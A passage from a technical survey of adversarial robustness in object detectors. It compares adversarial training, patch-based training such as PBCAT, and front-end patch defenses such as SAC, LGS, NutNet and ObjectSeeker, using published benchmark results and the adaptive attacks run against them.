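Part of the detectors' loss probably comes from adversarial training in general, because image classifiers also lose clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues say classifiers usually lose only a little, unlike detectors, but newer figures make this contrast look weaker. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet at a budget of 4, the robust models score between 50% and 84% on clean images, while the reference model scores 93.6%. The loss remains substantial when the two models have the same architecture. AP and accuracy are different scales, so the losses of detectors and classifiers are not directly comparable.

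The best-measured detector-specific cause of lost clean accuracy is the starting weights. Starting from a robust backbone instead of an ordinary one recovers 8.1 of the 21.0 points that Faster R-CNN loses on COCO, 11.0 of 25.3 for FCOS and 4.3 of 17.1 for DN-DETR. Li, Chen and Hu attribute this to the small size of detection datasets, which is plausible but unproven because they did not vary the number of detection images. The number of images can't be the whole explanation. COCO has seven times as many training images as PASCAL VOC, yet with the same recipe Faster R-CNN loses 21% of its clean AP50 on COCO at a perturbation budget of 4 and only 13% on PASCAL VOC at a budget of 8.

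Something else about COCO must therefore make it harder. It has four times as many classes, more objects per image and many small objects. Small objects can't account for most of the loss, since medium and large ones lose more points. The number of objects per image is a plausible cause, because all the objects share one perturbation, but testing this would require clean scores for images grouped by object count. The closest evidence is from Chen and colleagues' experiments, where giving classes equal weight in the attack slightly raised SSD's clean AP50 on COCO.

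Dong and colleagues measured a conflict between clean and attacked images, but only in one SSD on PASCAL VOC. This conflict describes the trade-off more than it explains why the trade-off is as large as it is.

### Recent results with a smaller loss

On COCO, the deeper ConvNeXt-T detector in the table above seems to have the best published combination of clean and robust AP under a strong attack. On narrower datasets, *LipSSD* shows almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. On KITTI, its looser version, SLipSSD, scored 80.0 on clean images and 53.8 under 40 steps of A_cls, compared with 79.8 and 22.9 for an ordinary SSD. On the runway images of LARD, SLipSSD scored 95.4 on clean images, compared with 95.1 for the ordinary SSD, but only 17.2 under A_cls.

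The attack budget in these tests was tiny, equivalent to changing each pixel value in a 1024 by 1024 image by about 0.14 out of 255 if spread evenly, although an attack can concentrate the change in a few places. On PASCAL VOC, where the budget was larger relative to the image, SLipSSD lost 13.6 points of accuracy on clean images.

*LipSSD* is one of the few detector papers to plot clean AP against robust AP for a series of models trained with different temperatures $\tau$. The curves cover A_reg and an attack that hides objects, but not A_cls, which did the most damage to LipSSD on PASCAL VOC. A developer who chose $\tau$ from these curves could therefore overestimate the robustness gained for a given loss of clean AP.

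## Training against adversarial patches

The adversarial training described so far protects against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, whereas a printed patch lets an attacker completely change a small region. PBCAT, a training method for this threat, raised a Faster R-CNN's AP50 on people wearing such patches from 37.3 to 77.6. In another experiment, a YOLOv5 learned to resist the patches in its training set but had almost no protection against new ones designed to attack the trained model.

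### What the attacker now searches for

With a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$, the inner problem of adversarial training becomes

$$\max_{m \in M,\; p} \; L(\theta, (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p, y).$$

The set $M$ fixes the patch's size, shape and allowed positions, and $p$ may take any value from 0 to 255. PGD can optimise the pattern as usual. The gradient doesn't directly show where to move the patch, so the attacker has to try different positions and compare the losses. An image with ten people may contain ten patches, each with its own best position.

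A printed patch can't change from one video frame to the next, so it has to work across many images. The attacker then looks for a universal patch:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t} \left[ L(\theta, A(x, p, t), y) \right].$$

Here $A$ pastes the pattern into image $x$ after a random transformation $t$, which imitates changes in viewpoint, distance and lighting. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, for example, describes patches optimised under colour changes, perspective changes and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The attack also penalises fine detail and invalid colours.

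Since the average covers the whole dataset, one universal patch can take many hours to optimise, and the best patch changes whenever the model's weights change. Training methods avoid this long optimisation by quickly optimising a patch for each image, by storing patches and updating them gradually, or by preparing a fixed collection in advance.

### Why robustness to small changes may not carry over

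With a perturbation budget of 8, a pixel of value 128 can reach at most 136. Inside a patch it can reach 255, a change almost sixteen times as large. A detector that resisted every perturbation within the budget could therefore still fail on a patch.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested adversarially trained classifiers against physical attacks in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They attacked a face recognition model with patterned eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the image. The most robust model, trained with PGD at a perturbation budget of 8, had an accuracy below 70% on clean images, a loss of about 20 points, and below 40% under strong eyeglass attacks. With stickers on stop signs, even the best adversarially trained model fell below 50% accuracy. The models were much more robust to the small perturbations they had trained on, so the researchers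 attribute the poor results to the mismatch between those perturbations and physical attacks. They propose training on images with an adversarial rectangle instead.

Training a detector against small changes to every pixel can make it more or less robust to adversarial patches. Li, Zhu and colleagues, who developed PBCAT, tested models trained this way, using Li, Chen and Hu's recipe. Under a patch attack on person detection, the training raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 37.3 to 56.1 but lowered FCOS's from 53.9 to 29.9.

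### Early patch training

In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) optimised the position of a patch along with its pattern. After each step on the pattern, their attack tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the move that raises the loss most. They trained small classifiers on batches of half clean and half patched images. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and they placed the 8 by 8 pixel patches outside the centre to avoid hiding the object.

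The table gives the classifiers' error rates, in percent, under the attack that searches for the best position. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Random noise | 99.9 | 79.9 |
| Optimised pattern, fixed position | 85.1 | 93.9 |
| Optimised pattern, random position | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| Optimised pattern and position | 45.1 | 10.6 |

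Training on patches in a single position gave little protection against patches in other positions. Training on patches with both the pattern and the position optimised did not raise the error on clean images in either dataset, whereas most training against small perturbations does.

However, each step of the position search needs four extra forward passes. When Rao and colleagues allowed every method 50 forward passes per training attack, random positions gave an error of 35.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.5% for the full search. Extra steps optimizing the pattern helped more than searching for a better position. On GTSRB, a search that tries only one random direction per step did best, with an error of 10.4%.

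Their tests also show that a weak patch attack can easily make a model look more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with patches at random positions had an error of 18.1% after 100 attack steps and 57.2% after 1,000.

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, dealt with universal patches by storing a set of them and improving them during training. Each stored patch $\Xi$ has its own target class and step size, which keeps the set varied. A training step works as follows:

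1. Pick a stored patch, or draw several and take the one with the highest loss.
2. Improve it with a few gradient steps on the current image, which gives a new patch $\xi$.
3. Update the model's weights on the image with $\xi$.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the new one: $\Xi \leftarrow 0.75\,\Xi + 0.25\,\xi$.

The stored patches already suit a slightly earlier version of the model, so a few steps are enough to make them strong again.

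Besides a classifier, Metzen and colleagues tested a YOLOv3 that detects traffic lights. The patches covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a light. On clean images, average precision was 41 for all training methods. Under the strongest attack, it fell to 9 with ordinary training and to 26 with universal adversarial training, which updates a single pattern one step at a time. Training with ten stored patches kept it at 35, or 38 if the patches started as pieces of real images instead of noise. The attacks did most of their damage by making the detector report traffic lights that weren't there, rather than miss real ones.

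This test used an IoU threshold of 0.1, so even poorly positioned boxes could count as correct. It also provides little evidence about patches that cover part of the object itself, such as those worn by a person or stuck on a sign.

### How PBCAT makes its training images

Li, Zhu and colleagues wanted a method that could handle many objects per image without a separate position search for each one. PBCAT starts from an adversarially pre-trained ResNet-50 and uses free adversarial training, in which one backward pass supplies the gradients for both the attack and the weights. For Faster R-CNN, it prepares each image like this:

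1. Give each labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a patch. Place a square at random near the centre of its box, with sides 28% as long as the box's diagonal.
2. Divide the square into 8 by 8 smaller squares, or sub-patches. Average the size of the loss gradient in each and keep the 32 with the highest values.
3. Move the pixel values in these sub-patches by 8 in the direction that raises the loss, up to a total change of 64.
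4. Change the whole image in the same way, but by at most 4.
5. Train on the image with both changes, and use each batch eight times in a row.

In a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the square is 40 pixels wide and each sub-patch is 5 pixels wide. The 32 selected sub-patches cover 8% of the box. Changes where the gradient is large strongly affect the loss, so the method finds promising positions without trying them one by one.

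Random placement stops the detector from working out the box from the patch, which it could do if the patch always sat in the same part of the box. The detector could also learn to treat any patch as a sign of an object, which would create false detections. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* gives this risk as a reason not to put patches on too many training objects.

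PBCAT trains on visible patches whose pixel values can change by at most 64 out of 255. It also makes a weak change to the whole image, which prepares the detector for attacks that cover more than a small square, such as patterned clothing. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that using larger patches instead made training less effective. They suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object.

They estimate that Rao and colleagues' method would need $n \times k \times (1+t)$ passes for each training image, with $n$ objects, $k$ attack steps and $t$ positions tried per step. With eight objects, 25 steps and four positions, that comes to 1,000 passes, compared with one for PBCAT. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of choosing positions by gradient, because much of the saving comes from free training, which other patch methods could also use. An implementation of Rao and colleagues' method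 could also reduce the number of passes by attacking several objects at once.

### Results for three detectors

Li, Zhu and colleagues trained detectors on COCO and tested them against four attacks. PGDPatch puts a small square on every object in the COCO validation images. The other three target people. AdvPatch is a printable square, AdvTexture is a repeating pattern for clothing, and AdvCaT is clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage. They optimised all patterns against the detector under test. The scores are AP50, and "small changes" means Li, Chen and Hu's recipe.

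| Detector | Training | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Small changes | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 37.8 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Small changes | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
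| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Small changes | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT has the highest score in every column for every detector. On COCO, though, its advantage over training on small changes is 7.1 points for Faster R-CNN and only about one point for FCOS and DN-DETR. The advantage may be smaller for those two because Li, Zhu and colleagues halved their limit on the patch's pixel changes to 32.

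The gains on people are much larger but uneven. FCOS resists the repeating texture far better than the camouflage, while DN-DETR does the opposite. Testing either detector on only one kind of clothing would therefore be misleading.

An ordinary FCOS still scores 53.9 under AdvPatch, so the attack is a fairly weak test of that detector. PBCAT improves on this score by only 4.1 points. The two clothing attacks reduce the scores of all the ordinary detectors to almost zero, so the improvements against them are more convincing.

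Longer training may explain part of PBCAT's advantage. PBCAT used 48 epochs, while Li, Chen and Hu's published COCO experiments used 24. Training length probably isn't the main reason, since doubling their schedule on PASCAL VOC slightly lowered robustness.

PBCAT lowered accuracy on clean images of people only slightly. In the two tests described in the previous section, its Faster R-CNN scored 95.4 on the Inria photographs, 0.8 points below the ordinary detector, and 92.5 on the computer-generated people, the same as the detector trained on small changes. Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of clean accuracy but don't report clean AP over all COCO classes, where earlier adversarial training lost the most.

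Training with PBCAT took 44 hours for Faster R-CNN, 38 for FCOS and 48 for DN-DETR. This was 10 to 16 hours longer than training on small changes, mainly because the code selects sub-patches on the CPU.

### Which parts of PBCAT matter

The next table compares versions of the Faster R-CNN training. The first row is again Li, Chen and Hu's recipe.

| Changes used in training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
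|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the whole image | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and small changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the sub-patches | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Half with the largest gradients (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone did not help even against AdvPatch, where it scored slightly below ordinary training. Adding small adversarial changes to the whole image fixed this. The combination still did worse against adversarial clothing than the small changes alone, until PBCAT replaced the full square with the sub-patches that had the largest gradients.

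PBCAT's results are very sensitive to its settings. Under AdvTexture, keeping the top half of sub-patches gave a score of 60.2, while keeping the top 30% gave 43.7 and the top 70% gave 19.0. Using 16 sub-patches instead of 64 gave 50.8, and also doubling the width of the square lowered the score to 24.6. The paper reports two scores under AdvTexture, 60.2 and 63.3, for what seems to be the same PBCAT detector.

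Li, Zhu and colleagues compared these settings using the same attacks as in their main results, and the clothing tests have only 130 images, so the final settings may be partly tuned to the tests. PBCAT's lead over training on small changes is probably too large for this to explain fully, but its scores could be lower against a new kind of clothing.

### New patches against a trained detector

PBCAT keeps changing its patches as the detector learns. A simpler approach is to generate a collection of patches first and then paste them into the training images. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster way to generate such a collection. It optimises a patch on a random subset of about 550 images from 23,453, saves the result, then continues from that patch with a new subset. This produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, while the usual method took 49.4 hours for one. The IPG patches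 were slightly weaker, hiding 60.0% of objects compared with 66.9%.

Lee and colleagues then trained a YOLOv5 on COCO with 50 of these patches, using equal numbers of clean and patched images. AP50 on clean images fell only slightly, from 65.8 to 65.5. They tested the detector on the training patches and on new ones they optimised against it.

| Detector | Test patches | Objects missed | COCO AP |
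|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Made for this detector | 62.1% | 26.3 |
| Patch-trained | Seen in training | 16.2% | 75.5 |
| Patch-trained | Made for this detector | 58.8% | 30.0 |

Adversarial training reduced the share of missed objects by 45.9 percentage points against patches the detector had already seen, but by only 3.3 points against new ones. An attacker who can rerun the optimisation to produce a new patch therefore removes nearly all of the benefit.

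Even the good result on familiar patches is doubtful, because the trained detector's COCO AP was higher with patches (75.5) than on clean images (46.8), although a patch should make an object harder to find. The detector may have learned that a patch marks an object, or the test may have included images from training. Lee and colleagues conclude that their method significantly improves the model's inherent robustness, but their results show only a slight improvement against newly optimised patches.

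One response is to train on patches, make new patches against the trained detector, and train again. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* describes up to five such rounds for YOLOv10. Each person in the COCO training images had a 25% chance of receiving a patch. COCO AP for people on clean images stayed at 58 or 59. Plain grey patches lowered the ordinary detector's score to 52, which shows the effect of covering part of a person.

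With one new patch per round, optimised patches lowered AP by another 10 points on average and by up to 16, and the results differed little between rounds. Three patches per round worked better, but detectors trained only on the newest patches became less resistant to those from the previous round. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set solved this. Patches from later rounds also did more damage on average than those from the first.

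### A different object or a different kind of patch

Attackers can also choose an object that the training didn't cover. Wu, Guo and colleagues adversarially trained one small YOLO on patched stop signs and another on patched people, to compare them with AdROD, which combines randomly generated detectors. Each YOLO lost 2.3 points of clean AP50 on COCO. The table shows how often patches fooled the one trained on stop signs.

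| Attacked object | Ordinary detector | Trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% |
| Traffic light, smaller patch | 44.3% | 23.4% |
| Traffic light, larger patch | 72.9% | 48.3% |
| Car, fixed patch position | 91.3% | 61.4% |
| Car, free patch position | 86.8% | 50.4% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% |

Some of the protection carried over to traffic lights and cars, but none to people. The stop-sign row shows one of four attacks on stop signs. The other three gave similar results, with success rates between 9.3% and 18.7% after training.

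These tests probably make adversarial training look better than it is. Wu, Guo and colleagues optimised the patches against the ordinary detector, not the adversarially trained one. The experiment in *IPG* suggests that new patches could be much more successful.

Robustness also depends on the type of patch. When Wu, Guo and colleagues covered stop signs with a faint semi-transparent pattern instead of a solid patch, the stop-sign detector lost its advantage and did worse than AdROD. The detector trained on people did worse still, since both the object and the type of attack were new to it. PBCAT may be less affected by such mismatches, because it trains on all 80 COCO classes and includes changes to the whole image. Its robustness to clothing patterns not used in training supports this, but nobody seems to have tested it on semi-transparent patterns.

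### Tests with printed patterns

Printing a patch usually weakens the attack, because colours, lighting and viewing angle differ from those used to optimise it. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of printed patch and found that they were less effective from farther away and in brighter light. Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that a defence that works against digital patches should therefore work at least as well against physical ones.

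Wu, Guo and colleagues attached a printed patch to a stop sign and drove towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on the ordinary detector until the car was 12 metres away. It then fooled the detector in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. The detector trained on stop-sign patches performed about as well as AdROD, which the patch fooled in 2.5% or 5.8% of frames, depending on the mode. The detector trained on people did much worse, as in the digital tests.

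The physical tests of PBCAT used four videos of people in adversarial clothing, filmed indoors and outdoors by the developers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. An ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed the people, while one trained with PBCAT found them in most frames. Neither paper reports printing a pattern optimised against an adversarially trained detector, so a determined attacker might do better than these tests suggest.

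## Finding and removing patches before detection

A front-end searches each image for a patch and covers or repaints it before the detector runs. Unlike patch training, this does not change the detector's weights. On COCO, one front-end raised a Faster R-CNN's AP50 under patch attack from 14.4 to 44.0 without reducing performance on clean images. The same front-end made no difference when people wore adversarial clothes.

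If the front-end outputs a mask $\hat{M}$ that is 1 wherever it detects a patch, the detector receives $x \odot (1 - \hat{M})$. Covering the patch also protects objects elsewhere in the image, because detectors use an object's surroundings to recognise it, as Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) point out in *Segment and Complete*. One front-end can serve many detectors without retraining. It can fail by missing the patch or by covering something the detector needs.

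### Steep gradients and high entropy

The simplest front-ends look for a visual property that most patches share. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, observed that patches contain many abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Their method, LGS, works as follows:

1. At each pixel, compute how steeply the values change horizontally and vertically. Combine the two into one number $g$ and rescale it to run from 0 to 1 across the image.
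2. Divide this map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. Set $g$ to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less, so that isolated edges survive.
3. Multiply each pixel by $1 - \lambda g$, with $\lambda g$ limited to 1.

When $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel with value 200 and $g = 0.3$ drops to 62, and any pixel with $g$ above 0.43 turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on an ImageNet classifier. A patch covering 2% of the image lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS restored it to 70.9%. On clean images, LGS lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. The drop is larger for detectors. Liu and colleagues found that LGS lowered a Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 on COCO from 49.0 to 42.7, and Wu and colleagues found that it lowered a small YOLO's from 56.2 to 47.2. Detectors probably depend more on fine texture because they have to find small objects and exact edges.

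Jedi looks for high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. In a small window where a share $p_k$ of the pixels has value $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

A window of a single colour has an entropy of 0 bits, one with equal numbers of black and white pixels has 1 bit, and one with 256 equally common values has 8 bits. *SpaNN* (2025), which proposes a method for detecting several patches at once, describes Jedi's steps. Jedi slides the window across the image and keeps the places where the entropy exceeds a threshold based on clean images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, completes these fragments into whole patches. Jedi then fills in the patch regions with plausible content.

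According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Jedi found 90% of patches on average and reversed up to 94% of successful attacks. Jedi performed much worse in later tests on detectors, described below.

### A segmenter trained on attacks against itself

Segment and Complete (SAC) replaces such fixed rules with a small segmentation network that labels each pixel as patch or not patch. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 55,000 images with patches made to fool a Faster R-CNN. However, an attacker who knows about this network can design a patch that fools both the network and the detector.

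They therefore added a round of adversarial training for the segmenter. The inner problem looks for the patch $P$ that the segmenter $s_\theta$ labels worst:

$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_{P} \; L_{\text{BCE}}\left(s_\theta(A(x, l, P)), M\right).$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch at location $l$, $M$ is the true patch mask, and $L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the binary cross-entropy loss, summed over pixels. The segmenter then trains on both clean images and these patched images, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The method needs no labelled objects, because the location where the patch is pasted determines the mask. It doesn't use the detector either, so each of the 200 attack steps runs only through the small segmenter.

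A second component, shape completion, repairs an incomplete mask. For a square patch with sides of $s$ pixels, the algorithm adds to the final mask every square of that size in the image that differs from the segmenter's output in at most $\gamma s^2$ pixels. If the segmenter gets no more than that many pixels wrong, the true square is among those added, so the final mask covers the whole patch.

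This certainty makes the mask larger than necessary. With $s = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the algorithm tolerates 2,000 wrong pixels. Even if the segmenter marks the patch perfectly, a square shifted by 10 pixels differs from it in exactly 2,000 pixels, so the mask extends 10 pixels too far on every side. SAC limits the excess by starting with a small $\gamma$ and raising it only until some square qualifies. It also tries several patch sizes. If no square qualifies at the largest $\gamma$, it treats the image as having no patch.

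The next table shows what each component adds, using AP50 scores. The attacker optimised a patch for each image through the entire system. xView is a set of overhead images.

| Defense | COCO, 100 × 100 patch | xView, 100 × 100 patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| Segmenter with adversarial training | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion (full SAC) | 44.0 | 22.1 |

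On COCO, adversarial training contributed 21.8 of the 29.6 points that the full system gained. Without it, the segmenter improved on the undefended result by only 4.3 points. On xView, shape completion added more than adversarial training did.

SAC left clean AP50 unchanged on both datasets. It still worked against circular, triangular and other patches, although it was trained only on square ones. But all the patches were digital and came from similar attacks, so they looked alike.

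### Searching without a fixed idea of the patch

A trained segmenter may fail on a patch unlike those in its training set. *PAD* (2024) instead relies on two signs that a region doesn't belong in the scene. One is semantic independence, which means that a patch's content has little to do with its surroundings, so the pixels of one reveal little about those of the other (low mutual information). The other is spatial heterogeneity, which shows up when compression affects a region differently from the rest of the image.

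The second sign works better for patches pasted in digitally, because they come from a different source than the photograph. A camera records a printed patch together with its surroundings, so this difference shrinks and mutual information becomes more useful. PAD gives the two signs equal weight by default and uses a large general-purpose segmentation model to outline the region.

Other front-ends use a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like. DIFFender finds regions that don't fit by using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. *DisPatch* (2025) describes a related method that regenerates the image and replaces only the suspicious regions with their generated versions. NutNet is a faster method based on the same general idea.

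Zheng and colleagues compared these methods for detecting people, using 11 detectors. They made the patches to fool each detector running without its front-end. The table gives the average AP50, the lowest AP50 for any combination of detector and attack, and the time per image. NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches.

| Front-end | Looks for | Mean AP50 | Lowest AP50 | Seconds per image |
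|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – | – |
| LGS | steep gradients | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 |
| Jedi | high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.42 |
| SAC | learned patch appearance | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 |
| NAPGuard | learned patch appearance | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 |
| PAD | content that doesn't belong | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32.10 |
| DIFFender | unlikely content | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12.24 |
| NutNet | unlikely content | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 |

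PAD and DIFFender are far too slow for video. NutNet did best both on average and in the worst case, and it processes about 14 images per second. Running times depend heavily on the implementation. LGS is 19 times slower than SAC here, but in Wu and colleagues' tests LGS added only a tenth to the detector's running time, while SAC made the system more than five times slower.

Cleaning the whole image instead of locating a patch has shown little benefit so far. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a small autoencoder raised COCO AP only from 16.4 to 17.0 on vehicle images covered with patterned noise.

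### Guarantees from masking many places

All these front-ends have to find the patch. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by masking the image in many places and running an ordinary detector on every masked version. Each mask covers everything on one side of a vertical or horizontal line, which removes any patch that lies entirely on that side. Zheng and colleagues ran ObjectSeeker with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, which gives 120 masked images because each line has two sides. ObjectSeeker then adds objects found only in the masked images to the detections from the unmasked image.

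The certificate for an object comes from a check on the clean image:

1. List every position where the threat model allows a patch.
2. For each position, find a mask that covers the patch completely.
3. Run the detector on the image with that mask. If it finds the object for every position on the list, the object is certified.

The masked image contains no pixel of the patch, so it is the same whatever pattern the attacker prints. The detector must therefore give the same output for it as in the check, even if the attacker knows the whole system.

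The guarantee covers only certain objects, and only attacks that use a single patch to hide them. It does not cover patches that make the detector report false objects. An object is also hard to certify if the patch can lie on top of it, because a mask that covers the patch also covers much of the object. Defending against more patches requires combinations of masks, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

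ObjectSeeker lowered a small YOLO's clean AP50 only from 56.2 to 55.7, but Wu and colleagues found that it took 96.6 times as long to run as the detector alone. At that ratio, an onboard computer that runs the YOLO at 66.9 frames per second would process less than one frame per second. Against a single patch made to fool YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker raised AP50 on people from 32.2 to 69.2, while NutNet raised it to 87.4. However, NutNet offers no guarantee, and the patch was not designed to fool it.

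According to Liu and colleagues, DetectorGuard, an earlier certified method, uses a separate module to estimate where objects are and raises an alarm if no detected box accounts for one of them. It doesn't recover the missing box, so the rest of the system must have a safe response, such as slowing the car down. In July 2026, *LipSSD* still described certified defenses for detectors as at an early stage.

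### Natural-looking and inconspicuous patches

Attackers can also make patches that are harder to find. Zhu, Su and colleagues published such an attack in 2021, with patches that are small and match the texture of the image around them. Zhu and colleagues minimise

$$L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{area}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{texture}},$$

so the attack pays a penalty for covering a larger area or for standing out. They build each patch from several rectangles. A rectangle normally has sharp edges, which give no gradient for moving or resizing it, so they blur the edges and optimise position, size and pattern together. One small patch made Faster R-CNN label a person as a teddy bear with 64% confidence. They report that the patches resist a network trained to recognise patched images. The attack is digital, and it predates most of the front-ends described here.

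Zheng and colleagues tested GNAP and DM-NAP, two attacks that use a generative model to make patches look like ordinary pictures, such as one of a dog. The table compares AP50 on people under these attacks and under two others that make conspicuous patches.

| Attack | No defense | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (conspicuous) | 36.6 | 48.8 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
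| AdvPatch (conspicuous) | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| GNAP (natural) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP (natural) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

SAC does nothing against natural-looking patches, and the other front-ends help only a little. But natural-looking patches are also much weaker: a detector protected by SAC scores 73.5 under GNAP, which is natural-looking, and 48.8 under T-SEA, which is conspicuous. An attacker who only wants to hide people is therefore still better off with the conspicuous patch. The natural-looking one makes sense for someone who also has to avoid attention from passers-by.

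Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking patches and others, although earlier researchers had thought that natural-looking patches escape because they contain less of it. The natural-looking patches differed more in their overall statistics, which suggests that the front-ends had not been trained on anything like them. Retraining on a much wider collection of patches supports this explanation. It raised SAC's score under GNAP from 70.0 to 76.9 on a held-out part of the data. It also raised SAC's score on AdvCloak, a type of patch missing from the new collection, from 4.2 to 71.3.

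Several patches in one image were less of a problem. Going from one patch to three lowered YOLOv3's AP50 by 4 to 6 points, whether the defense was SAC, LGS, Jedi, PAD or NutNet.

### Patterns that cover the object

A front-end can find a patch and still fail, because covering the patch also covers the object. Zheng and colleagues found that larger patches were easier to locate but left detectors with lower AP. Clothing is the extreme case, because masking a patterned shirt and trousers leaves little of the person visible.

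*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defenses for Faster R-CNN against printed clothes. One of the defenses was the detector that Li, Chen and Hu adversarially trained on small changes to the whole image. Two people wore each outfit and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which the detector missed the person.

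| Defense | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for the adversarially trained detector | Clothes made for three detectors at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| LGS | 28.1 | 78.9 | 82.8 |
| Jedi | 78.9 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
| SAC | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | 5.5 | 76.6 | 64.8 |

The three detectors in the last column were the undefended one, the adversarially trained one, and one that limits unusually strong internal features. SAC and NAPGuard match the undefended detector exactly in every column, so they probably found nothing to remove. LGS, Jedi, SAC and NAPGuard failed even though the outfits were designed to fool other detectors, not these front-ends.

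In a digital test, adversarial training protected the detector well against clothes designed to fool the undefended detector, with an AP50 of 62.7, but AP50 was only 6.0 against clothes designed to fool the adversarially trained one. That is far below the 39.6 that Li, Zhu and colleagues reported for the same kind of training against camouflage clothing. Zhang and colleagues didn't require their pattern to look like camouflage, which gave the attack more freedom. They did not test PBCAT, the patch-training method from the previous section, whose scores might also fall against such clothes.

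The same experiments show that front-ends can harm detection even when there is no attack. With harmless random textures on the clothes, SAC lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 88.5 to 48.5 and FCOS's from 63.7 to 29.6. LGS, Jedi and NAPGuard lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 by about a point at most. PAD did well in Zheng and colleagues' digital tests, but in their photographs of printed patches, it often misidentified people as patches and removed them. Measuring clean AP on COCO wouldn't reveal SAC's problem, so developers should also test front-ends on harmless objects with strong patterns.

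### Attacks through the front-end

The front-end is part of the system, so an adaptive attack has to optimise the patch through it. Many front-ends contain steps with no useful gradient, such as a threshold that turns a probability of 0.51 into 1 and 0.49 into 0. An attacker can get around this by running the real front-end in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, treating each such step as if it had returned its input unchanged. Liu and colleagues used this method on SAC's thresholds and on several simple filters. The table shows AP50 on COCO with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels.

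| Defense | Clean | Patch made for the detector | Patch made for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Blurring | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| Patch training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |

The adaptive attack removed more than 90% of LGS's benefit. LGS had worked much better in Naseer and colleagues' own adaptive test, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 88% to 18%. Their attacker had a harder task because it had to make the classifier output one particular wrong class.

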